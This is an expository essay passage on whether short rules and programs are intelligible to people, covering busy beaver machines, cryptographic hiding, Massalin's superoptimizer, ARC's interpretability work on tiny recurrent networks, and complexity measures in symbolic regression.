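The most notable five- and six-state machines that people have studied all turned out to have fairly simple descriptions. According to Brubaker, some researchers had expected the longest-running machines to be "spaghetti code" with no simpler description. The simple descriptions are encouraging because the search that found these machines did not favor intelligible ones. They are weaker evidence about machines in general, because people can report only the simple descriptions they find. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists seven six-state machines that behave chaotically and nobody has connected to any known mathematical problem.

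Logical depth does not capture the difficulty here, because it measures the time it takes to produce an object, while people often want to know which of two short answers is true. When the machine halts after 47 million steps, its tape consists of the block 001 repeated 4,095 times, apart from a few cells at the ends. A simple loop prints that almost immediately, so the result is shallow. The answer to whether a machine halts is shallower still, because it is a single bit and a trivial program can print either value.

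### Antihydra

A six-state machine called Antihydra shows how hard such a question can be. Its table takes 56 bits to specify, and people have already recast it as arithmetic. The calculation starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down if the result isn't whole. A score starts at 0 and goes up by 2 for each even number, including the initial 8, and down by 1 for each odd number. The machine halts if the score ever reaches −1, which means that odd numbers have turned up more than twice as often as even ones. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and the score after each is 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11.

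At the end of October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* still listed the question of whether it halts as unsolved. Nearly everyone expects it to run forever. If odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, the chance P(n) of ever falling from a score of n to −1 would satisfy

P(n) = ½ P(n − 1) + ½ P(n + 2)

and the solution is 0.618… to the power n + 1, where 0.618… is (√5 − 1)/2. Researchers have simulated about 275 billion rounds, and the score now exceeds 137 billion. The estimated chance of halting is below 10 to the power −28 billion.

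Probabilistic forecasts can be wrong here because the numbers follow from a rule, not from coin tosses. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probabilistic models have predicted that machines would certainly halt when they provably never do. For another six-state machine, the estimate is a 3/5 chance of running forever and a 2/5 chance of halting, so even the informal forecast is inconclusive.

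Antihydra also has a formula that is shorter than the machine's table but no easier to use. BusyBeaverWiki shows that the number at round n, minus 1, is the whole-number part of K × (3/2)ⁿ for some constant K. But K is the limit of the sequence divided by (3/2)ⁿ, so the obvious way to calculate enough of its digits is to run the rule. Even with the formula, people still have to work out how often the whole-number part is odd, which closely resembles a long-standing problem of Kurt Mahler's.

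Some shortcuts exist. The numbers grow longer with every round, so doing t rounds one at a time takes work proportional to t². Greg Kuperberg wrote a program that uses fast multiplication to handle large blocks of rounds together, and its running time is almost proportional to t. A process can therefore be partly reducible, meaning that people can speed it up greatly but can't skip to the end.

In other cases people know exactly what a machine is for but still cannot say whether it will halt. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. They also describe a 748-state machine that halts only if ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory, contradicts itself. The machine's table takes about 17,000 bits. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by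 Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from those axioms. Anyone can understand that the machine searches for a contradiction, but this limit on proof applies equally to people and computers.

Computers have begun to do the kind of translation that Michel did by hand. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for patterns in simulated runs, turns them into rules on numbers, and proves the rules in Lean, another proof-checking program. According to *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a Russian press report on the work, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge obtained proved rules for 11 six-state machines that nobody had documented before. They still don't know whether any of the 11 halts. So an AI system can help make a rule easier to read and use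 while its most important consequence remains unknown. BusyBeaverWiki counted 1,303 undecided six-state machines as of 30 October 2026, or 608 after grouping equivalent ones.

### Rules that cryptographers hide

Cryptographers design rules to be hard to predict, which nobody did with Rule 30 or Antihydra. Their work provides the strongest case in principle that a short rule can be impossible for people to understand.

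A pseudorandom function is a rule with a short secret key that lets its holder quickly calculate the output for any input. Without the key, nobody can efficiently distinguish the rule from a table of random entries, however many inputs and outputs they have time to collect. The data look incompressible to them, although a modest-sized program and a key of perhaps 128 bits would generate all the data. In 1986 Oded Goldreich and colleagues showed how to build such functions if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

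The rule behind a pseudorandom function is hidden only from people who lack the key. Program obfuscation is meant to hide how a program works even from someone who has the entire obfuscated version. Ideally, that person could learn nothing from it beyond what they could learn by running it. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. A weaker version, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees only that if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Researchers have constructed it, but its security depends on several unproved assumptions, including that certain systems of linear equations are hard to solve when some of the equations contain random errors.

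Obfuscation shows that a program can be unintelligible to everyone who reads it, but not that the shortest program for the same task is unintelligible. The obfuscated program is much longer than the original, so a search for short programs would return the original instead if it could find it.

RSA, a widely used encryption method, gives a more compact example. The rule "cube the number and keep the remainder on division by 55" turns 7 into 13, because 343 is 6 × 55 + 13. The rule "raise to the seventh power and keep the remainder on division by 55" turns 13 back into 7, and it reverses the first rule for every number from 0 to 54. The two rules are equally short. The exponent 7 is found by using the factors of 55, which are 5 and 11. If the divisor has hundreds of digits and only its maker knows the factors, everyone can apply the first rule, but nobody else has a practical way to discover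 the second. Anyone who is told the second exponent can easily use it, so RSA gives little reason to think that people couldn't use such a rule if a machine found it for them.

### Whether a learner could find such a rule

Kearns and Valiant turned this into a result about machine learning in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. They imagine that Alice publishes an encryption rule, Bob uses it to send her messages, and Eve listens in. Eve can make training data by encrypting messages she chooses and recording each encrypted text with its original. Each pair is an example of decryption. If a learning algorithm could efficiently work out the decryption rule from such examples, Eve could read Bob's messages.

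From this they prove that no efficient algorithm can learn all Boolean formulas of moderate size from examples if at least one of three problems is hard: reversing RSA, factoring certain large numbers, or recognising which numbers are remainders of squares. The same holds for finite automata and for a simplified kind of neural network. An efficient learner could not do even slightly better than guessing, whatever form it uses to express what it has learned, as long as it can evaluate that form quickly. Angluin shows in *When Won't Membership Queries Help* that, under similar assumptions, letting the learner choose its own inputs doesn't help with Boolean formulas and several other classes.

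If a learner starts from ordinary data and ends up predicting new cases well, the rule behind the data cannot have been hidden as thoroughly as a decryption key. An efficient procedure was able to find some regularity in the data, which offers some hope that people who study the trained model may be able to find it too. This argument holds only for rules that a learner found in data, because someone who already knew a decryption key could write it directly into a network.

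Marxen and Buntrock found their machine by searching among candidates for one that ran for a long time, rather than by inferring it from examples. Wolfram found his axiom for logic in a similar way, by testing the 288,684 candidates with six NANDs until two survived. Such a search needs only a way to test each candidate, so the result may have no regularity that a learner could have detected. The same is true when the test is a program that verifies proofs. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports on a claimed proof that its human author does not yet fully understand.

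Blind search soon becomes impossible, however, because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Researchers could list the five-state machines, at 44 bits each, and the six-state machines, at 56, only because removing duplicates cut the totals to about 181 million and 33 billion. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. When a search finds a description hundreds of bits long, either many descriptions would have passed the test or something guided the search, such as partial credit for candidates that came close. Cryptographers design ciphers so that a nearly correct key earns no partial credit. The hopeful argument therefore applies to most long descriptions that machines find by search. It is weakest for very short ones, such as busy beaver tables and six-operator axioms, which a program can find by trying every candidate.

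People may not be able to grasp a rule that a machine has learned from data. In learning theory, an efficient algorithm may take billions of steps. A person who did one calculation a second through a forty-year career would complete about 288 million, fewer than an ordinary laptop does in a second. The cryptographic results exclude only rules that no efficient procedure could find, and they don't limit how many parts a learned rule may have or how many different jobs each part may do.

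## Small programs and networks in which each part does several jobs

Good programmers give each variable one purpose and a name that describes it, and they keep separate tasks in separate parts of a program. These habits make programs easier to read but longer. A search for the shortest program tends to merge and reuse parts until a single bit or number does several jobs. Researchers have closely studied this in machine-code programs of a few instructions and in neural networks with a few hundred weights.

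### A sign function in four instructions

Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, described a program that takes a machine-code program and looks for the shortest one that computes the same function. It tries every one-instruction program, then every two-instruction program, and so on. One of its tasks was the sign function, which gives 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. A C compiler for the Motorola 68020 processor produced nine instructions for it. Most programmers would need about eight, using comparisons and conditional jumps, and clever ones could manage with six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version with no comparisons or jumps.

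The program uses two storage locations, here called A and B, and a carry flag. The flag is a single bit that shows whether the last addition or subtraction carried or borrowed past the leftmost bit. The input x starts in A, and the answer ends up in B.

| Instruction | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A to itself | A = 10, carry 0 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = −10, carry 1 |
| Subtract B and the carry from B | B = 0, carry 0 | B = 0, carry 0 | B = −1, carry 1 |
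| Replace A with 0 − A − carry | A = −10, carry 1 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = 9, carry 1 |
| Add B and the carry to B | B = 1 | B = 0 | B = −1 |

The carry flag changes its meaning halfway through. The processor stores negative numbers with a 1 in the leftmost bit, and doubling x pushes that bit into the flag, so after the first instruction the flag means "x is negative". The second instruction sets B to −1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise, whatever B held before. The third borrows unless x was zero, so the flag now means "x is not zero". The last instruction doubles B and adds the flag, which gives −2 + 1 = −1 if x is negative, 0 if x is zero, and 1 if x is positive.

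The third instruction needs the carry for only one input, −2,147,483,648, the most negative number that fits in 32 bits. Doubling this number overflows and leaves A at 0, so without the carry the third instruction would not borrow, and the program would answer −2. Massalin tested candidates on −1,000, 0 and 456, and then on every number from −1,024 to 1,024. A version without the carry in the third instruction would pass all these tests and fail on one of about 4.3 billion possible inputs. Someone who tidied up the program without knowing this could easily break it.

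Massalin called the logic "really convoluted" but could still follow it. An earlier version of the superoptimizer used a full logical comparison to check each candidate, so it could test only about 40 programs a second. Running candidates on test inputs instead raised this to 50,000. Massalin then inspected the resulting programs by hand, which was not difficult because they were only 4 to 13 instructions long. None had turned out to be wrong.

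The longest result converts an eight-digit decimal number to binary. The digits sit side by side in one 32-bit location, four bits each. A pair of digits H and L is stored as 16H + L, but its value is 10H + L, so the program has to subtract 6H. It isolates 16H, divides it by 8 to get 2H, and subtracts that three times. These six instructions work on all four pairs at once, because the pairs never interfere with one another. Another twelve instructions join the pairs together. In the code, only the pattern of bits in a constant marks where one pair ends and the next begins.

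Some sequences turned up repeatedly. The first two instructions of the sign function also appear in the program for absolute values, and another sequence, which selects one of two numbers depending on a third, appears in the programs for the minimum and maximum. Massalin thought one of the most interesting results was a better understanding of how arithmetic and logical instructions fit together. A reader who has learned one of these sequences can recognise it in other programs. The sign function takes only three instructions on the Intel 8086, because a single instruction replaces the first two.

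### How many variables people can relate at once

The sign program has only three changing quantities, but a reader has to keep track of how each affects the others. The psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues measured the limits of this ability in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. If a fertiliser helps only in wet soil, the interaction is two-way. If that is true of wheat but not of barley, the interaction is three-way. The participants, 30 academics according to the University of Queensland (2005), completed written descriptions of interactions shown in bar graphs.

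Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and the participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

The study was small and used one kind of task, which the researchers chose because it is hard to break into smaller problems. People can handle programs with hundreds of variables because they can usually deal with a few at a time, or treat several as one. The limit should matter most when a search has removed the separations between parts that let people do this. Short descriptions may be especially likely to lack these separations, but a long program can be just as tangled.

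### Addition on a circle

A network's weights can look meaningless and still have a short explanation in other terms. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network trained to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder on division by 113. They found that the network treats numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock, and adds them by combining rotations. If the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, then each possible answer c gets the score

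cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, the answers on either side of the correct one score 0.998, so one circle hardly separates them. The network adds up the scores from several circles with different values of k, and only the correct answer does well on all of them.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in the same year that some networks learn a different method for this kind of task. These networks average the two numbers' positions on a circle instead of combining the rotations. The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum of the two angles, or in the opposite direction, and doubling either angle gives the sum. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the numbers, so these networks give weaker signals for some pairs than for others, even though the difference is irrelevant to the answer. People who know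 only that a network adds correctly can't tell which method it uses.

Both explanations depend on a concept, rotation, that mathematicians already had. Once they recognised it, they could describe many weights together.

### Finding the second-largest number

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks meant as test cases for full understanding. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC points to earlier work on modular addition but does not think researchers are close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks. Large language models can easily do the same tasks, so ARC regards understanding these networks as practically a prerequisite for completely understanding large ones. This is also relevant to microscope AI, the proposal to study what a model has learned without letting it act.

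The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. A network with d hidden neurons keeps d values, written together as h, and updates them like this:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

scores = W_oh hₙ

Here xₜ is the number just read, n is the length of the list, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The three W's are tables of weights. W_hi connects the input to the neurons, W_hh connects the neurons to one another, and W_oh turns their final values into one score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. A network with d neurons has d + d² + nd weights, so one with two neurons and a list of two numbers has 10.

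ARC built a 10-weight version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1:

| | Weight from the input | Weight from neuron 1 | Weight from neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Score for the first position | none | 1 | −1 |
| Score for the second position | none | −1 | 1 |

Given the list (1, 2), the network first reads 1. The neurons receive 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. The network then reads 2. Neuron 1 receives −1 from itself and 2 from the input, for a total of 1. Neuron 2 receives 1 from neuron 1 and −2 from the input, for a total of −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The scores are 1 and −1, so the network picks the first position, which is correct because 1 is the second-largest number in the list.

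Each neuron does two jobs. After the first step, neuron 1 holds the first number if it is positive, and neuron 2 holds its absolute value if it is negative. After the second step, neuron 1 holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and neuron 2 holds the amount by which it falls short. The same weights store a number at one step and subtract it at the next. The network is still easy to explain because it subtracts the first number from the second. Its answer is right unless the two numbers are equal.

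### Mechanistic estimates and surprise accounting

The trained network, which also has 10 weights, is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. To ARC, explaining a network like this means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, which is deduced from the network's structure. Sampling instead means running the network on random inputs and assuming that it will perform similarly on the rest.

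ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network whose inputs are strings of n bits. A crude argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling therefore gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate is only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing known about the network's structure connects those hundred inputs to the others. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the mechanistic estimate can't rise to 1 until someone supplies that explanation.

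ARC judges estimates in two ways. One compares their average squared error with that of sampling when both use the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, works much like the two-part code for data:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Surprise accounting evaluates an explanation using two terms. The first measures, in bits, the coincidences in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour remains given the explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* demonstrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs.

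| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the final OR always has one true input. The full explanation needs the pattern of NOT gates, but that pattern hardly helped by itself. Someone who judged progress by the total could therefore have abandoned that line of investigation too early.

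ARC says that it fully understands a network when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For the trained 10-weight network, the total is about 40 bits. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, but the coefficients differ between six wedge-shaped regions of possible inputs. ARC's accounting goes as follows:

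- Checking the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size, takes 14 bits.
- In four of the regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger, which takes 4 bits.
- In the other two, the coefficients need to be nearly equal. They match to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, which takes 11 bits for each region, or 22 in all.

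The small mismatch in the last two regions causes the errors. It slightly tilts the line at which the network changes its answer away from the line where the inputs are equal. The sliver between the two lines covers about one part in 2π × 2,048 of all directions, or roughly 1 in 13,000. This closely matches the measured error rate, and almost no surprise remains. ARC finds it plausible that training used about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, but ARC did not measure this figure.

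### The networks with 32 and 432 weights

A case-by-case analysis soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next network ARC describes has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is 98.5 percent accurate. ARC found approximate symmetries in it that allow one calculation to cover several regions. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is 99.99 percent accurate.

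The largest network that ARC has worked on in detail has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers, and has 432 weights. It is right 95.3 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. ARC has explained only part of it. Five neurons have weights close to 0, 1 or −1, and with those weights rounded, their new values after reading a number x are:

- neuron 2: ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
- neuron 4: ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)
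- neuron 6: ReLU(n₂ − x)
- neuron 7: ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)
- neuron 1: ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

where n₂ is the previous value of neuron 2, and so on. The numbers 3, 8 and 5 show what these formulas do.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, so their sum is the largest number so far. Each of the other three neurons holds a maximum minus the latest number, 5. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of all the numbers, neuron 6 the maximum without the 8, and neuron 1 the maximum without the 3. Leaving out the 3 doesn't change the maximum, but leaving out the 8 lowers it from 8 to 5, so 8 must be the largest number and 5 the second-largest.

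Neuron 2 feeds all five of these neurons, including itself. Neuron 1's next value depends on five quantities, which is more than Halford's participants could relate at once. ARC could explain this value because the quantities combine. The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the largest number so far, and adding neuron 6 and subtracting neuron 7 gives the maximum with one number left out. A reader who has these concepts doesn't have to consider the five values separately.

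Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, so each may depend on the previous values of many neurons as well as on the number just read. ARC has found no comparable way to group those values. It built a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten maxima with one number left out and is right 99 percent of the time, but most of the trained network's neurons do not correspond to any in the hand-built one. The rounding errors also grow as the analysis moves to more complicated neurons.

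The comparison suggests that training fit into 16 neurons a task that an easily readable network does with 22. With the same layout, 22 neurons would need 726 weights instead of 432. But the larger network is more accurate, and nobody has shown that a readable design needs at least 22 neurons. A better test would be to train networks of several sizes and see whether the larger ones are easier to explain. Gradient descent might produce dense connections even in a network with more neurons than it needs, since nothing in the training rewards keeping jobs separate.

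### What others have found since

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. Several readers took up the puzzle, and one approximated the values of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 using only the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the number of steps since the largest appeared. The fit explained about 99 percent of the variation, though closer to 95 percent on some subsets of the data. It did not explain most of the other neurons, so it did not show how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

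Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the network was always right when he set every input except the two largest to zero. The errors therefore come from the other inputs, which should not affect the answer. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so the network seems to have few or no spare neurons. He also found that it represents its answer in two ways, depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

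In Keane's most developed explanation, the neurons' values follow a spiral over time, and the angle indicates the position of the second-largest number. A small offset distinguishes the two possible orders. Once the active neurons at each step are known, the rest of the calculation is linear, and a single matrix can replace all the steps after the two important numbers have appeared. But each ordered pair of positions has its own matrix, and ten positions make 90 such pairs. ARC replied that he seemed close but would have to deduce the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Nobody appears to have met the challenge yet.

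ARC has had more success with much larger networks whose weights are random. In May 2026 ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that predicts the average output of such networks without running them. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes values through a series of layers that each have their own weights, whereas a recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than sampling across a wide range of limits on computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same error.

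Those networks have 327,680 weights, over 700 times as many as the one ARC can't explain, so the number of parts can't be the main difficulty. In a wide random network, individual contributions largely average out, and a few statistics such as means and correlations are enough for a good estimate. Training makes particular combinations of neurons matter, and ARC says its method would need information about which combinations to follow. *Competing with sampling* adds that even random recurrent networks are likely to be much harder than random MLPs, because sharing weights between steps allows more structure to arise. ARC has since launched a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve its estimates, but the contest is also about random networks.

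### ARC's standard and ordinary understanding

ARC asks for more than people usually mean by understanding. Its hand-built network shows that people understand a way to find the second-largest number, and its analysis of five neurons shows that the trained network uses part of that method. Most engineers would call this substantial progress, but ARC calls the explanation incomplete because it does not predict the network's 95.3 percent accuracy, including its errors. It is also hard to predict the accuracy better than sampling does. Running the network on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and a laptop can do that in moments.

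The standard is more permissive in other ways. ARC says that an explanation may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, if an algorithm can use it to make good estimates. ARC conjectures that an explanation roughly the network's size or smaller always exists, and that estimates based on it can match sampling. If this is true, every network has an explanation in ARC's sense, though many may have none that a person can follow. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not" interpretability.

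The digits of pi show the same difference. Nobody can explain why each digit appears equally often, but ARC accepts an argument that treats the digits as random when no structure in them is known, and that predicts a frequency of one tenth until someone points out a reason to revise it. ARC would also accept a plain list of the facts a network has memorised, as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise. A person would probably say that neither the argument nor the list explains why the facts are as they are.

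By the three grades used for the pi program, the 432-weight network is partly understood. A person can read it, since one list takes about 2,600 multiplications, or about seven hours at ten seconds each. People can also use it to a limited extent, because they can predict from Keane's experiment that the network will be more reliable when the two largest numbers are far larger than the rest, although he tested only the extreme case in which the rest are zero. People can't yet explain how most of the neurons contribute to the answer. ARC's researchers have put substantial effort into the network and several outsiders have also tried, which is fair evidence that nobody understands it fully. But Keane and other readers made progress, so a full explanation may still be found.

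### Whether 432 weights are short

At 32 bits each, the network's 432 weights take 13,824 bits. That is tiny for a neural network but much longer than an ordinary program for the same task, which could sort the list and look up the original position of the second number. Such a program fits on a line or two and is always right. The network is therefore far from the shortest description of how to find the second-largest number, so its opacity is not evidence that the shortest description of a task can be opaque.

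The network might still be a fairly short description of its own behaviour, including its mistakes. Much of the 32-bit precision is probably unnecessary. The explanation of the 10-weight network used only about four bits per weight. At that rate, 432 weights would take about 1,700 bits, roughly the length of Gibbons's program for pi. But this is only a guess, because nobody has measured how many bits the larger network needs.

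Much of the difficulty may come from the limited language available for the solution. It consisted of only 16 neurons, ReLU and one set of weights for every step, with no way to name a position or store a list. A rule that takes a short sentence in English has to be spread across all those weights, much as the single word "differ" takes at least four NANDs. ARC also fixed the number of weights in advance, so training maximised accuracy at that size instead of finding the shortest accurate network. Massalin's search minimised length directly, and its programs, though convoluted, were short enough for one person to check them all.

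## Formulas found by symbolic regression

Symbolic regression is an automated search for a formula that fits data. It searches for the formula's form as well as its coefficients, whereas ordinary regression adjusts only the coefficients of a form that a person has chosen, such as a straight line. Researchers use symbolic regression largely because they hope to understand the result. Scientists have had centuries of practice with formulas, so they should find a machine's formula easier to understand than a table of weights. If shortness were enough to make a description intelligible, the effect should be easiest to see in these formulas.

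### How the search works

A symbolic regression program usually stores a formula as a tree. Each operator is a node with branches to the things it operates on, and every branch ends in a variable or a constant. For example, a dropped ball falls 4.9 × t × t metres in t seconds. The tree for this formula has five nodes: two multiplication signs, a constant and two copies of t.

The most common method, genetic programming, imitates natural selection. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) describes the steps. The program creates a population of random trees and measures how well each fits the data. It then picks parents, often by drawing a few trees at random and keeping the best. Mutation changes one part of a parent, for example by replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign. Recombination replaces a branch of one parent with a branch of another. For example, replacing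 the t in 3 × t with the branch t × t from t × t + 2 gives 3 × t × t. The program keeps the better trees, old and new, and repeats the cycle.

The new tree, 3 × t × t, has the right form for a falling ball but the wrong constant. After one, two and three seconds the ball has fallen 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres. On these distances the tree has an average squared error of 118, while the straight line 12.6 × t has an error of 43, so a program that compared the two at this point would choose the wrong form. Many modern programs therefore adjust the constants in each tree before comparing them. Here, changing the 3 to 4.9 removes the error. Aldeia compared 25 methods and found that most of the top performers fitted constants at some stage.

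The search can still miss the best formula because there are far too many to try. The longest formula in AI Feynman, a standard test set of physics equations, has 40 nodes when written as a tree. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) estimates that this tree alone can be labeled with the available operators and variables in about 1.4 × 10³² ways. Specifying one of them takes about 107 bits, compared with 56 for the rule table of a six-state Turing machine. The program therefore relies on partial successes to guide it, and these can mislead. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GenSR* that two formulas with similar structures can behave very differently, while cos²x and 1 − sin²x look different but are always equal.

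### A list to choose from

A longer formula can nearly always fit the data more closely, even if only by fitting the noise. Many programs therefore return a list, known as the Pareto front, in which each formula is more accurate than every shorter one the program found. The table shows part of such a list from *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026). PySR, a widely used program, produced the list for one equation of a dynamical system. The letters a, b, r and s replace the original variable names, and each constant counts as two nodes.

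| Size | Error (millionths) | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,042 | s |
| 3 | 176 | a − b |
| 5 | 31.2 | (a − b) × r |
| 6 | 24.9 | (b − a) / (−0.734) |
| 10 | 7.3 | a × s − (b − a) × 1.255 |

PySR also scores each formula by how far the logarithm of the error falls for each node added. Among these five, a − b has the best score, while the last formula has the lowest error. The formulas of sizes 5 and 6 have similar errors but describe the system differently. In one, the difference between a and b matters more when r is large, while in the other, r has no effect and the difference is always multiplied by about 1.36. Someone who knows what r measures might see at once which is more plausible.

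The list also leaves out formulas that are only slightly worse than another of the same size, as de França and Kronberger (2025) object in *rEGGression*. Their tool stores every formula that one or more searches visited and lets a user ask for those that contain or lack a given pattern. If the data look like a decaying oscillation, for instance, the user can ask for formulas that multiply an exponential by a cosine.

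This should help people find a formula they understand. But a published formula may then be intelligible because a person picked it for that reason, so published successes probably overstate how often the raw output of a search is intelligible.

### Two formulas with five nodes

The formulas xy + z and sin(exp(x/y)) both have five nodes, and a reader who knows the symbols can follow either. In the first, raising z by 1 always raises the answer by 1, and raising x by 1 raises it by y. The second is easy to use only for some inputs. When x/y is well below zero, the exponential is so small that the sine hardly changes it, and the answer is close to exp(x/y). But when y is 1 and x is near 10, increasing x by less than 0.0003 takes the sine through a complete cycle, so someone who knows x to only three decimal places can't tell whether the answer is positive.

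De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023) make the same complaint in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* about a competition they ran in 2022, which scored simplicity only by the number of nodes in a formula. They note that f(g(h(x))) has four nodes and f(x) + h(x) × g(x) has eight, yet the longer one can be easier to reason about.

Some researchers have tried to penalise this kind of nesting. *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression* (Kommenda, Beham and colleagues, 2021) gives a constant a score of 1 and a variable a score of 2. Addition adds the scores of its parts. Multiplication and division add one to each part's score and multiply the results, and a square or square root squares the score. A sine, logarithm or exponential raises 2 to the power of the score inside it. (The printed rule cubes the score for a square root, but squaring it reproduces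 the published values.) The measure Aldeia uses gives every symbol a weight, such as 2 for a constant and 6 for a sine, and multiplies each operator's weight by the total score of its parts. The table applies both measures to five formulas.

| Formula | Nodes | Kommenda's measure | Aldeia's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy + z | 5 | 11 | 81 |
| sin(exp(x/y)) | 5 | about 10¹⁵⁴ | 900 |
| exp(sin(√x)) | 4 | 65,536 | 450 |
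| 7x² + 3x + 5 | 9 | 17 | 234 |
| exp(−x²) | 5 | 1,024 | 280 |

Both measures separate the first two formulas, but by very different amounts. Researchers set the weights by hand, and small choices can change the order. Aldeia's measure gives 7x² + 3x + 5 a score of 234 if the tree adds all three terms at once, but 690 if it adds them two at a time, which makes the quadratic more complex than exp(sin(√x)). Neither measure accounts for familiarity. Anyone who has studied statistics will recognise exp(−x²) as a bell curve and be able to sketch it from memory, yet both measures rate it as harder than the quadratic.

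Penalising nesting can also make formulas longer. When Kommenda and colleagues ran searches on nine test problems with their measure, the most accurate formulas for each problem averaged between 47 and 86 nodes, compared with 21 to 61 when the searches minimised length instead. The differences in accuracy were mostly insignificant. Nobody asked readers which set they found easier, although Virgolin and colleagues later based a measure on a survey of readers.

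A formula's structure matters partly because it determines whether people can study its parts separately. In *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) define transparency by whether a reader can understand two small models and then combine them. They argue that judging interpretability by size becomes a problem as the number of variables grows, because either symbolic regression is useful only for problems with few variables or very large formulas still count as interpretable. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) notes that it also matters whether the variables mean anything to the reader.

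### How many nodes are too many

Aldeia, an experienced researcher, remarks in passing that formulas with more than roughly 10 or 20 nodes "may already strain human interpretability". *Traffic Modelling and Prediction via Symbolic Regression on Road Sensor Data* (2020), however, calls a 49-node tree acceptable for people who manage roads, partly because its terms correspond to physical lanes. Neither judgement is the result of an experiment, and the second was made by the people who built the model.

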